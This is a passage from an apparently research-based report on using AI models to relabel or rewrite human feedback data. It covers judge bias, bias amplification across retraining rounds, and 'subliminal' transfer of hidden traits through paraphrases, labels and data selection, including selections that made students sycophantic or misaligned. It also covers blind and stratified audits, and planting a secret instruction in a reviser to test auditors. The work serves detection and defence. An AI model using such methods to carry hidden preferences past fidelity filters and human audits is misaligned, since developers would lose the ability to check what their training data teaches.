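The judges did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse, when asked which answers came from their own student models, so asking a judge about a conflict of interest won't reveal one. But a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, so their answers had recognisable features. When Li and colleagues had another model remove the answers' style before judging, one pair's score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Judges seem to reward a familiar style, and they do so most on subjective questions, where a developer has no answer key to check the judgment against.

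Similar overlaps occur in practice. In PrefCleanBench, GPT-4o was one of the detectors and also judged the trained models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes a longer-running case, in which developers used Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxicity, to filter training data and then to grade the models trained on the filtered data. If the tool wrongly rates a community's ordinary speech as toxic, the filter removes that speech, and the tool then scores the model well for not producing it.

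### When repeated rounds amplify a bias

Many developers train a model, have a judge select its best answers and train the next model on those. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round, the model produces several answers, the judge picks one with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the next model learns only from the picks. They prove that the judge's average rating keeps rising until the model produces only the answers the judge rates highest, provided the first model could already produce them.

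A small lean is enough. Suppose half of a model's answers are in style A, the judge sees two answers at a time, and it picks A over B 60% of the time. If $s$ is the current share of A, the next share is

$$s' = s^2 + 2s(1-s)\times 0.6$$

The first term covers pairs where both answers are in style A, and the second covers mixed pairs. The share of style A rises to 55% after one round, 74% after five and 89% after ten, and eventually approaches 100%. The judge applies the same preference in every round, but to data that earlier rounds have already shifted toward style A.

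Adding human data to every round limits the drift. If half of the human answers are in style A, the share of all answers in that style settles at a level that depends on how much human data the developer adds.

| Human share of each round's training data | Where style A settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 25% | 64% |
| 50% | 55% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the selector chooses between two candidates, their limit on the drift applies if human data outnumber the selected data. Choosing among more candidates requires a larger share of human data. The human data need not be new, since the proof reuses the same source each round, but they must be free of the judge's influence. If the developer first cleans them with the same judge, they too shift toward the judge's preferences. Human data limit the drift but do not remove it, as the last row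 shows.

In their image experiments, a classifier selected pictures from a model's output. When it rewarded pictures that looked like aeroplanes, the model was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. The mix of pictures also became uneven when the classifier rewarded any picture it could identify confidently, whatever it showed. A "quality" score may likewise look neutral but favour some kinds of answer. Adding real pictures, at twice the weight of the selected ones, kept the mix roughly even.

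Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, reach a related theoretical result for product recommendation systems. When a platform repeatedly retrains on choices that its own system shaped, the recommendations narrow and the rarest options can disappear first. By analogy, a view held by a few labellers would be at greater risk of disappearing than style B, which has 400 votes.

Iterative label refinement, which Ye and colleagues use to repair demonstrations, limits the reviser's influence in each round by replacing at most 15% of the set. But the replacements remain in the data, so after four rounds models could have written up to 60% of it. A developer who runs such a method for many rounds needs to keep the original answers and return some of them to the training set.

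### Are human labellers any less biased?

Human feedback is already biased before a model revises it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that OpenAI chose its labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers. People also favour longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that adjusting for length substantially reorders model rankings in crowdsourced comparisons. A reviser might therefore remove more bias than it adds.

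The measurements by Bharadwaj and colleagues only partly support this hope. Reward models favored lists about as much as people did, so a reviser's preference for lists would change little. They favored flattery slightly less than people did, but favored jargon and vagueness much more. Prompted judges favored flattery and vagueness much more than people did. These comparisons also use the human majority as the standard, so they can't show a model doing better than people, as it sometimes should on factual questions. Hosking and colleagues found that assertive wording affects how many errors people notice, and a reviser that checks sources could catch some of the errors people miss.

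When labellers have opposite tastes, their biases partly cancel out, whereas a single reviser applies the same bias to every example it changes. Human labellers share some biases too, but a developer can detect these by recruiting different people, and can honestly attribute the result to the labellers.

Trying to remove a bias can create another. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with an exaggerated feature always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, two features the models had not overvalued before this training. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people prefer the longer answer. When a prompt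 asks for a detailed explanation, people have good reason to choose a long answer, and a reviser that penalises length everywhere will overrule them.

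## Can a faithful-looking rewrite carry a hidden trait?

A careful reader could notice many of a reviser's changes, such as a reversed argument or a missing "perhaps". But a model can also pass on a trait, such as a preference, through text that has nothing to do with it. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up such a trait by training on a teacher model's output.

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They gave a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) saying that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model, on the rest. According to *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. But a reviser's job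 is closer to rewording what a person wrote than to continuing number lists, which look nothing like human feedback.

### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues tested whether paraphrases can carry a hidden trait. They had Claude write 1,000 plain sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify small objects. The teacher was GPT-4.1 nano with a system prompt saying it loved a particular animal. They had it paraphrase each sentence about 15 times and told it to preserve the original intent and ignore its own views.

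GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed paraphrases containing words linked to the animal, which for dolphins included "ocean", "swim" and "pod". For dolphins and eagles, a second judge rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted.

The student was another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, fine-tuned on 10,000 of the surviving paraphrases. A control student trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher, the same model without the system prompt. The researchers then asked each student 50 questions about its favourite animal, repeating each question 200 times. The table shows how often the answer was the animal in question.

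| Animal | Before training | Neutral teacher | Teacher with the preference | Effect of the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | +19.1 points |
| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | +11.1 |
| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | +3.6 (not significant) |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | +2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | +2.1 |
| Dolphin, hostile sentences | 31.8% | 34.4% | 52.5% | +18.1 |
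| Eagle, hostile sentences | 14.0% | 13.5% | 26.3% | +12.8 |

The neutral teacher is an important control because its paraphrases also raised the preference for eagles, by 5.3 points. Comparing the eagle student with the untrained model would therefore have overstated the effect by about half.

In the last two rows, the original sentences insulted the animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. Students trained on faithful paraphrases of these insults still came to prefer the animal, about as much as with unrelated sentences. Frequent mentions of the animal don't explain this, because neutral paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect.

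A few paraphrases softened or reversed the insult. One sentence said that ecosystems would benefit from "reallocating dolphin budgets", and the paraphrase recommended redirecting funds towards dolphins. The second judge found only seven such cases for dolphins, or 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases.

The unrelated paraphrases may also contain faint traces of the teacher's tone. Words that appeared in the eagle teacher's versions but not the neutral teacher's included "adventures" (12 times), "harmony" (10) and "enjoy" (9). Nobody would notice so few words when reading 10,000 sentences. The difference may also be due to chance, since the researchers ran no statistical test on the word counts. They didn't have people check the paraphrases either.

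The experiment shows that a strict fidelity filter can let a trait through, but not that most traits get through. Three of the five animals showed little or no effect, and neither dogs nor flies showed any in an earlier version. The experiment also covers only one model and one kind of preference. Skills can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student trained on those answers got better at counting letters. A control student stayed at the original model's 26.6% accuracy.

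### How unrelated text could carry a preference

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the activations pushes the model's behaviour in a particular direction, for instance towards talking about cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" works mostly like a steering vector, and that the student learns this vector. They measure the two vectors as

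$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h(s,x) - h(s_0,x)\big], \qquad v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_0,x) - h(s_0,x)\big]$$

where $h$ is the original model's activations, $x$ is a prompt, $s$ is the system prompt with the preference and $s_0$ is a neutral one. The first vector is the average shift that the system prompt causes, and the second is the average shift that fine-tuning causes. The two turned out to point in similar directions.

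On this account, the vector makes the teacher mention cats more often and also shifts unrelated choices, such as which number comes next, in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but not the other shifts. A student that starts from the same weights can reproduce those shifts by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

Blank and colleagues tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept its system prompt, students acquired almost none of the preference. Students did acquire it when the vector replaced the system prompt. Undoing the student's own shift along the learned vector removed more than half of the preference, so the vector explains much, but not all, of the effect. The researchers found the same pattern when Llama 3.1 8B with a preference for tigers paraphrased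 ordinary instruction data.

The explanation also suggests why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't. Across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred were mostly those whose vectors could directly change the model's stated favourite. In Qwen, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no such effect, and none of those four preferences transferred. GPT-4.1 nano may have a more effective vector for dolphins than for owls, but outside researchers can't inspect its activations to check.

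### Does the effect depend on LoRA?

Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions it can change in each block of weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning.

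Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the system prompt. One Qwen student named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt from its training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. This may offer little protection, because a developer may well train and deploy a chatbot with the same prompt. Sometimes the markers that separate turns in a conversation were enough shared context for the effect to appear.

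*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that a preference can transfer without LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every LoRA rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set didn't have the same effect, as higher-rank students given 40 passes over 10,000 lists still showed less preference for cats than students given two passes over 25,800.

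Feng and colleagues suggest that learning the preference is a simple change that helps the student fit all the examples, while memorising them requires a separate adjustment for each. Anything that favours simple changes would then favour the preference. Penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values also strengthened transfer, which is consistent with this explanation. A developer who uses LoRA or such a penalty to limit what a model picks up from a reviser might increase transfer instead.

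We can't tell from these results which kind of training Gisler and colleagues' students had, because they were trained with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose. For a developer with about 13,000 demonstrations, the size of OpenAI's early SFT set, full fine-tuning is probably safer than LoRA if rewritten answers carry hidden traits the way number lists do.

### Transfer between different models

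The reviser is often unrelated to the model in training. Yang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o-mini to rebuild data for Mistral, Llama and Qwen. The steering account predicts little hidden transfer in such cases, because different models represent the same idea with different vectors. Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the number lists Qwen had written under the same trait.

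Cloud and colleagues originally concluded that teacher and student must share a base model for a hidden trait to transfer. But Feng and colleagues later observed weak transfer between different base models, and they report that Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues did too.

A related effect called phantom transfer crosses between models more readily. The teacher favors something like the United Kingdom and answers ordinary instructions, and a judge that knows the target removes any answer with even a subtle sign of the preference. Students from other model families can still acquire the preference from the remaining answers. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that these answers keep slight traces of it, which people and model judges can often identify. The transfer therefore seems to depend on meaning, like the visible changes that revisers make, and less on quirks that only a copy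 of the same model would pick up.

### Can labels alone carry a trait?

A reviser that flips a label supplies no text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels can still carry a preference. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy, acting as judge, measured how much a system prompt about loving a certain animal raised the probability of each list. The list with the largest increase became the chosen answer, and the list with the smallest became the rejected answer. The researchers used DPO to train one student on these pairs and another on the same pairs with every label flipped.

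The student trained on the judge's labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the student trained on flipped labels on 82% of questions for cats and 96% for lions. For pandas, the figure was only 52%, about chance. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process images, where numerical labels for an unrelated task passed on part of a visual preference.

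Magistrali and colleagues describe each label as a single bit (one yes-or-no choice), but their judge also picked which two of the five lists to compare. There are 20 ways to pick a winner and a loser from five lists, so each pair could carry up to 4.3 bits. A reviser that flips a tenth of the labels in an existing dataset supplies at most about 0.5 bits per pair, whereas a written answer can carry hundreds of bits.

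The labels also came from the judge's internal probabilities. The effect was inconsistent when the judge instead compared two lists and picked one, which is closer to how a developer would use GPT-4o to clean data. When only a system prompt biased the judge, the effect reversed for all three animals, and students with flipped labels usually favoured the target more. So this experiment shows that labels can transfer a hidden trait, but gives little reason to expect this from ordinary relabelling.

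Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, studied a judge that scores a student's answers during reinforcement learning. The students wrote invented words or numbers, and the judge was a copy of the student's base model with a preference for one animal. The preference transferred to the student in 17 of 46 valid settings, but the effects were small. A typical one changed the relative odds of two animal names by roughly 7%, and the animals that students named shifted in only two settings. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model from the student's own family. Those judges' preferences did affect their scores, but the answers they scored higher were not the ones that would have passed the preference to the student.

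### Can deleting examples carry a trait?

Discarding adds neither text nor labels, yet the choice of what to keep can still carry a trait. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* introduced a method that selects pairs from an existing preference dataset. As Feng and colleagues describe it, a model scores each pair by

$$w = \big[\log \pi(y^+ \mid x,s) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x,s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

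where $y^+$ is the chosen answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $s$ a system prompt such as "You really love owls". A pair scores highly if the system prompt makes the chosen answer gain on the rejected one. The developer keeps the highest-scoring pairs, with their original labels, and trains a student on them with DPO.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used this method to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. Students trained on these pairs became more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the system prompt, than students trained on a random selection. The effects also appeared when the student was a different model from the one that chose the pairs. Deleting pairs can therefore pass a trait between unrelated models, even though the remaining answers and labels are unchanged.

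But these selections were deliberate and kept only about 3% of the data. A cleaning filter usually keeps most of the data and doesn't select pairs for fitting a hidden preference, so any effect is likely to be much weaker. The risk is higher if the filter compares the probabilities a model assigns to the two answers, as Kong and colleagues' method does, and if that model has a strong preference of its own. A strong DPO penalty could also increase the risk. In Feng and colleagues' tests, students barely acquired the preference at $\beta = 0.02$ and acquired it more strongly at 0.16 than at 0.04.

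### How much of this applies to human feedback?

In all these experiments, a model with the trait wrote, labelled, scored or selected every training example. A developer correcting human feedback usually changes only some of it. If a model rewrote a tenth of 13,000 demonstrations, it would produce 1,300 answers, far fewer than the 10,000 paraphrases in Gisler and colleagues' experiment. The remaining human answers would also dilute the effect of the rewrites. With so few rewrites from an unrelated model, visible changes to content and style are probably a much bigger problem than hidden traits.

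The risk is greatest when a company uses one of its own models to rewrite large amounts of data for another model built on the same base. Iterative label refinement does this by having copies of the model in training write the replacements. An exact copy has no trait to pass on that the student lacks, but in Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the teacher differed from the student only in its system prompt, and developers routinely give revisers system prompts. If a prompt tells the reviser to be extremely cautious, the student might become more cautious on subjects that the rewritten answers never mention, though this case is untested. A developer can reduce the risk by using a neutral prompt and a reviser from a different model family.

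## Which checks show that a reviser has biased the data?

The most common safeguard is to have a person approve each correction. This catches obvious damage, such as a rewritten demonstration that no longer answers the question. It is much less likely to catch a subtle bias, because people who see a model's answer first tend to adopt it.

### Why approval is weak evidence

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses fixed before data collection. They had 410 crowdworkers label quotes from community conversations. The main part used 200 quotes from New York about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic, and workers could apply any of 20 labels, such as "Getting back to normal". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

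A control group worked without help. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted on the form.

| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
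| Quotes labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The last two rows come from the group that saw plain text. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. For one label, "Health Education & Support", F1 rose by 0.56, from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's suggestions did not change, so the whole rise came from people choosing labels closer to them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

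A developer could easily mistake these results for good data. The labellers felt more confident and agreed with each other more often, and developers usually treat agreement as a sign of quality. The labellers spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quote, compared with 54 seconds unaided, although they may have spent the extra time answering a question about the suggestions.

The experiment doesn't show that the suggestions were wrong, and some may have identified labels that people had overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), for example, a model correctly labelled an Italian speaker as vegetarian after the human annotators had missed it. But once people have seen a suggestion, a developer can't use their agreement to determine whether it was correct or merely plausible.

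Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript unaided and another with GPT-4's labels showing. Their average agreement with GPT-4 rose from 43.9% to 71.5%, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect. Leaving out one expert who was interrupted, they also worked faster, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. Four people are too few to measure the effect precisely, but agreement was higher with suggestions for every expert and every transcript.

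The same experts had earlier drawn up the list of topics. Two of them started from GPT-4's list of 22 and mostly merged or removed entries, ending with 12. The two who worked unaided ended with 27. All four finally agreed on 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed completely, including policing and surveillance. Someone who approves rewritten demonstrations may likewise overlook omissions, which are harder to notice than bad sentences.

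The simplest remedy is to ask for the person's judgement first. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of privacy preferences, annotators submit their choice and an explanation before they see an AI-written comparison of the answers. *WhoSaidIt* also withholds the model's output until people have made their initial judgements. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) shows reviewers the model's label but makes them select their own instead of clicking "approve". Requiring a selection may not help much, since Schroeder and colleagues' workers still followed plain-text suggestions when they had to select the labels themselves.

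### Auditing without showing which version is which

In a blind audit, people judge a random sample of the reviser's work without knowing what it changed. The procedure depends on the treatment:

- *Flipped labels.* The auditor sees the prompt and both answers in random order, with no label, and can choose either answer, call them equally good or reject both.
- *Rewritten demonstrations.* The auditor sees the original and the rewrite in random order and can reject both. A separate question asks whether they say the same thing.
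- *Discarded pairs.* The developer mixes discarded pairs with kept ones and has people label them all afresh. If people confirm the original label about as often in both groups, the filter has been deleting good labels.

The separate question about meaning matters because people may prefer a smooth rewrite even if it changed the writer's argument. Hiding the source of a rewrite won't always work, because some auditors will recognise a model's style.

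If a model does the auditing, it needs the same precautions. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave five models pairs of summaries written by a single model, but labelled one summary as a language model's work and the other as an older system's. The labels shifted between 29% and 51% of the verdicts in the direction they favoured, compared with a blind test. A model is also a poor choice to audit another model from its own family. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), adding an auditor from the same family raised a Qwen model's accuracy on questions with a misleading appeal to authority only from 66.5% to 74.0%. An auditor from another family did better on three of the four biases tested, though the best auditor depended on the bias.

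### How many corrections to audit

Suppose auditors uphold 320 of 400 randomly chosen flips, or 80%. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{400}} \approx 0.039$$

or about four percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 76% and 84%. That is just enough to clear the break-even rule's threshold of roughly three in four.

Suppose a bias affects only 2% of the flips, such as those where the original label favoured a refusal. About eight of the 400 audited flips will be affected. Even if the auditors reject all eight, the overall acceptance rate falls by at most two points, which is within the margin of error.

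Checking small groups within the same sample doesn't solve the problem. If auditors reject a fifth of all flips, a group of eight has about a 6% chance of containing four or more rejections. Among 50 groups of that size, about three would have that many by chance.

The developer should therefore stratify the audit by dividing the flips into groups and drawing a set number from each. Suppose 200 of 10,000 flips reversed a vote for a refusal.

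| Group | Flips | Audited | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for a refusal reversed | 200 | 100 | 31 (31%) |
| All others | 9,800 | 300 | 243 (81%) |

The audit still covers 400 flips, but it now shows that most of the changes to votes for refusals were wrong. By the break-even rule, the developer should discard all the pairs in that group and keep the other flips. To estimate the overall share of correct flips, the developer has to weight each group by its size, which gives 80% ($0.98 \times 0.81 + 0.02 \times 0.31$). Dividing 274 by 400 would give a misleading 68.5%.

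Revisions can usefully be grouped by the direction of the change (towards longer answers, or away from refusals), the topic, the original labeller and the reviser's confidence. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) took a stratified sample of 198 chatbot answers, 5% of one model's output, and collected three human ratings of each to check a model judge. The judge's scores correlated at 0.56 with people's average ratings of how technical an answer was and at 0.42 with their ratings of its helpfulness. A sample that small can test a judge overall, but it leaves few answers in any narrow group. Four of the five raters were the study's own researchers.

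Auditors make mistakes too. If they pick the wrong label 15% of the time, about the slip rate implied by some of the earlier repeat tests, and a share $t$ of the flips are right, the share they uphold is

$$u = 0.85t + 0.15(1-t)$$

If auditors slip on 15% of pairs, and every pair has a right answer, upholding 80% of the flips would mean that about 93% of them were right. A developer can estimate the slip rate by having auditors judge some pairs twice. A majority vote of three auditors would reduce a 15% slip rate to about 6%, if their mistakes are independent. Adding auditors doesn't correct a bias they all share, so the developer should recruit some from the groups whose labels the reviser changed most.

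### Checking which way the corrections lean

A stratified audit works only if the developer chooses the right groups. Comparing what the labels favour before and after correction can suggest which groups to check.

The biased detector in the earlier example flipped 2,750 of 10,000 labels, 1,750 towards the longer answer and 1,000 towards the shorter. A gap that wide would almost never arise by chance if flips in either direction were equally likely. A developer can find it by comparing the revised labels with the originals and counting the words in each answer, without asking anyone to judge the answers.

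The gap alone doesn't prove that the reviser is biased. If the original labellers had wrongly favoured short answers, good corrections would also shift the labels towards longer answers. But the gap gives the developer a reason to audit the flips in each direction separately. In this example, that audit would show that only the flips towards longer answers are unreliable.

Length is easy to measure, but a developer may not think of every feature that matters. Movva and colleagues' WIMHF can find features automatically. It derives them from the answers alone, so a developer can use the same features to compare the original labels with the flipped ones.

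Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, extract written rules instead. In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a list of principles called a constitution. The inverse method starts from the judgements and looks for principles that would reproduce them:

1. A language model reads each labelled pair and proposes rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
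2. The method groups similar rules.
3. It keeps one rule at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to the pairs, noting whether the rule picks the chosen answer, picks the rejected one or doesn't apply.
5. The method drops rules that don't help or rarely apply, and ranks the rest by how many more labels they get right than wrong.

To test this, Findeis and colleagues made 30 pairs that followed three invented rules, including a preference for cats over dogs. The extracted rules often matched the invented ones closely. In a harder test, they reversed the labels on 648 pairs and extracted rules from half. A model using those rules agreed with 61% of the reversed labels in the other half, compared with 34% without the rules. So the method can describe preferences that the model would reject. This matters when a reviser has overruled people.

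They also found that preferences differ between datasets. When the rule "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" applied, the answer that fit it won 58.0% of the time in PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, but only 40.8% of the time in votes from Chatbot Arena. A developer could check a reviser by extracting rules from the labels before and after correction and testing every rule on both versions. If correction moved the Arena figure from 41% to 58%, the reviser would have reversed the users' preference.

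A rule can predict the labels without being the reason for them, and different sets of rules can fit the labels equally well. The model that applies the rules can also distort the result. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with rules that opposed its own preferences, even when GPT-4o had extracted the rules. A developer should therefore use a model unrelated to the reviser and read some of the pairs behind each rule.

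Comparing original demonstrations with their rewrites could show what the reviser tends to add or remove. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compare sets of texts. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B and use a sparse autoencoder to turn the model's internal activity into about 61,500 labelled features. They then list the features that are more common in one set of texts than in another. Using this method, they found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than other leading models.

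The method can also find features that occur together unexpectedly, such as a habit that affects rewrites in only one language. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with unusual combinations, including Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, and their method recovered the combinations. A language model asked to find correlations in the same texts was unreliable, and its answers changed with the order of the texts.

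Somebody still has to read the results, and the labels can be obscure. When a model wrote answers in an "organized" tone, one of the top differences was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content". Goodfire, which built the autoencoder, also removed many features related to harmful content, so a developer checking for changes in such content could miss them.

### Can the model stand in for a person?

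Before using a model to relabel data, a developer can test whether the model agrees with people as closely as people agree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 examples. It leaves out one person at a time and compares that person's labels, and the model's, with everyone else's labels.

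Suppose Ana and Ben prefer answer A, Chloe prefers answer B, and the model picks A.

| Person left out | Others chose | Model agrees with | Left-out person agrees with | Better match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A and B | One of two | One of two | Tie |
| Ben | A and B | One of two | One of two | Tie |
| Chloe | A and A | Both | Neither | Model |

Over all the examples, let $f$ be the share in which the model matches the others at least as well as the left-out person does, and $h$ the share in which the person matches at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats that person if the data show, with statistical significance, that

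$$f > h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the human annotators after a correction for running several tests at once.

They tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations, which is the task closest to relabelling preference pairs. But MT-Bench has only about two experts per example, so leaving one out usually leaves a single opinion to match, which makes this failure weaker evidence than it looks. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are also old, and newer ones may pass.

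Whether a model passes can also depend on the question. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed when judging colour but struggled with shape. A developer should therefore run the test separately for each kind of correction, using people who haven't seen the model's labels.

A pass doesn't show that the model is unbiased. Calderon and colleagues prove that on tasks with fixed categories, a model that always predicts the majority's choice gets a perfect score on their measure of how often a model does at least as well as a person. Such a model would overrule Chloe and everyone else in the minority every time. For subjective tasks, the researchers propose a modified test that gives weight to minority opinions. The allowance also lets a model pass when it agrees with people slightly less than they agree with each other. A bias that affects 2% of pairs would appear in about two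 of 100 examples, too few to change the result.

### Comparing the trained models

Some biases are easier to find in a model's behaviour than in its training data. A developer can look for them by training the same base model on different versions of the data.

| Training data | What the comparison adds |
|---|---|
| Original data | Shows whether any treatment helps |
| Flagged examples discarded | Shows whether correction is better than discarding |
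| Same number discarded at random | Shows whether the flags matter, or only the smaller dataset |
| Flagged examples corrected by reviser A | Shows the effect of the planned correction |
| Same examples corrected by unrelated reviser B | Shows preferences that A and B don't share |

All versions need the same settings, and each needs several training runs because the random seed alone can change a score more than the treatment does, as it did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

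The developer then needs human judgements that no reviser has changed. Before cleaning begins, the developer can set aside 2,000 preference pairs and have several people relabel each one. If a model predicts about 70% of these labels correctly, the margin of error is about two percentage points. Using only the old labels would be cheaper, but any mistake the original labellers shared would count as correct. For rewritten demonstrations, people should compare the trained models' answers without knowing which data produced them.

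Scores from other models aren't a substitute. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared language models' predictions about which qualities attract readers against real engagement on online platforms. The models' preferences were consistent with one another but didn't necessarily carry over to real answers, and may have put too much weight on explicitly logical presentation. The result shows how models can agree on something that users don't care about, although a developer wouldn't want to train for engagement directly, since it isn't the same as quality.

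An average score can also hide a bias. A model trained on reviser A's version of the data might refuse twice as often as one trained on reviser B's, yet have the same overall accuracy. The developer should compare refusals, length, flattery and results for different groups of people separately. If the two models behave the same way, the revisers may share a bias, as GPT-4o and Llama may have in Li and colleagues' study of preference leakage.

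Training comparisons may be the only way to find a trait that leaves no visible sign in the data, such as the love of dolphins that passed through faithful paraphrases. Even then, somebody has to ask the trained model about the right subject, and a developer would be unlikely to ask a customer-service chatbot for its favourite animal. But the developer can read the reviser's system prompt and test whether the instructions in it, such as a call for caution, have spread to unrelated subjects.

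### Planting a bias to test the checks

When an audit finds no bias, the data may be clean or the audit may be too weak to detect it. A developer can tell which is more likely by planting a known bias in the data and seeing whether the auditors notice it.

A developer can test whether its auditors would detect bias by giving a copy of the reviser a secret instruction, such as to prefer answers that recommend expensive products, and mixing its corrections with the genuine ones. The auditors then follow their usual procedure without knowing the instruction or which corrections came from the copy. Afterwards, the developer removes the planted corrections to keep them out of the training data.

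Suppose auditors normally uphold 80% of corrections, and the developer investigates if they uphold fewer than 76% in a random sample of 400. If the auditors reject every planted correction, the chance of an investigation is as follows.

| Share of corrections planted | Chance of an investigation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2% |
| 2% | About 12% |
| 10% | About 96% |

This audit would find a bias that affects a tenth of the corrections, but would usually miss one that affects a fiftieth. Auditors will accept some of the planted corrections, so the real chances of detection are lower. Repeating the audit with different planted biases gives an estimate of how many the checks miss. If auditors find 12 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 60%, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

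*BA-DPO* (2026) shows how to plant a bias in the human labels instead. It signs the answers in UltraFeedback with names from different groups. Sixty simulated annotators, each with a known bias for or against certain names, then vote on the answers, with four votes per pair. Before preference training, the model signs with every group of names equally often, so any later imbalance must come from the votes.

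The experiment tests a training method, but a developer could use similar data to test a reviser. This test has a clear correct result, which ordinary feedback rarely has, because the name under an answer doesn't make it better. A good reviser should reduce the planted bias without creating a new one. If one group of names wins 60% of otherwise equal comparisons before correction and 75% afterwards, the reviser has made the bias worse.

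Auditors who can detect a planted bias about names may still miss a real one about politics or dialect. Planted biases also tend to be cruder than real ones. Whoever designs the planted biases should therefore vary their strength and subject, and should not also design the audit.

### Keeping the originals and disclosing the changes

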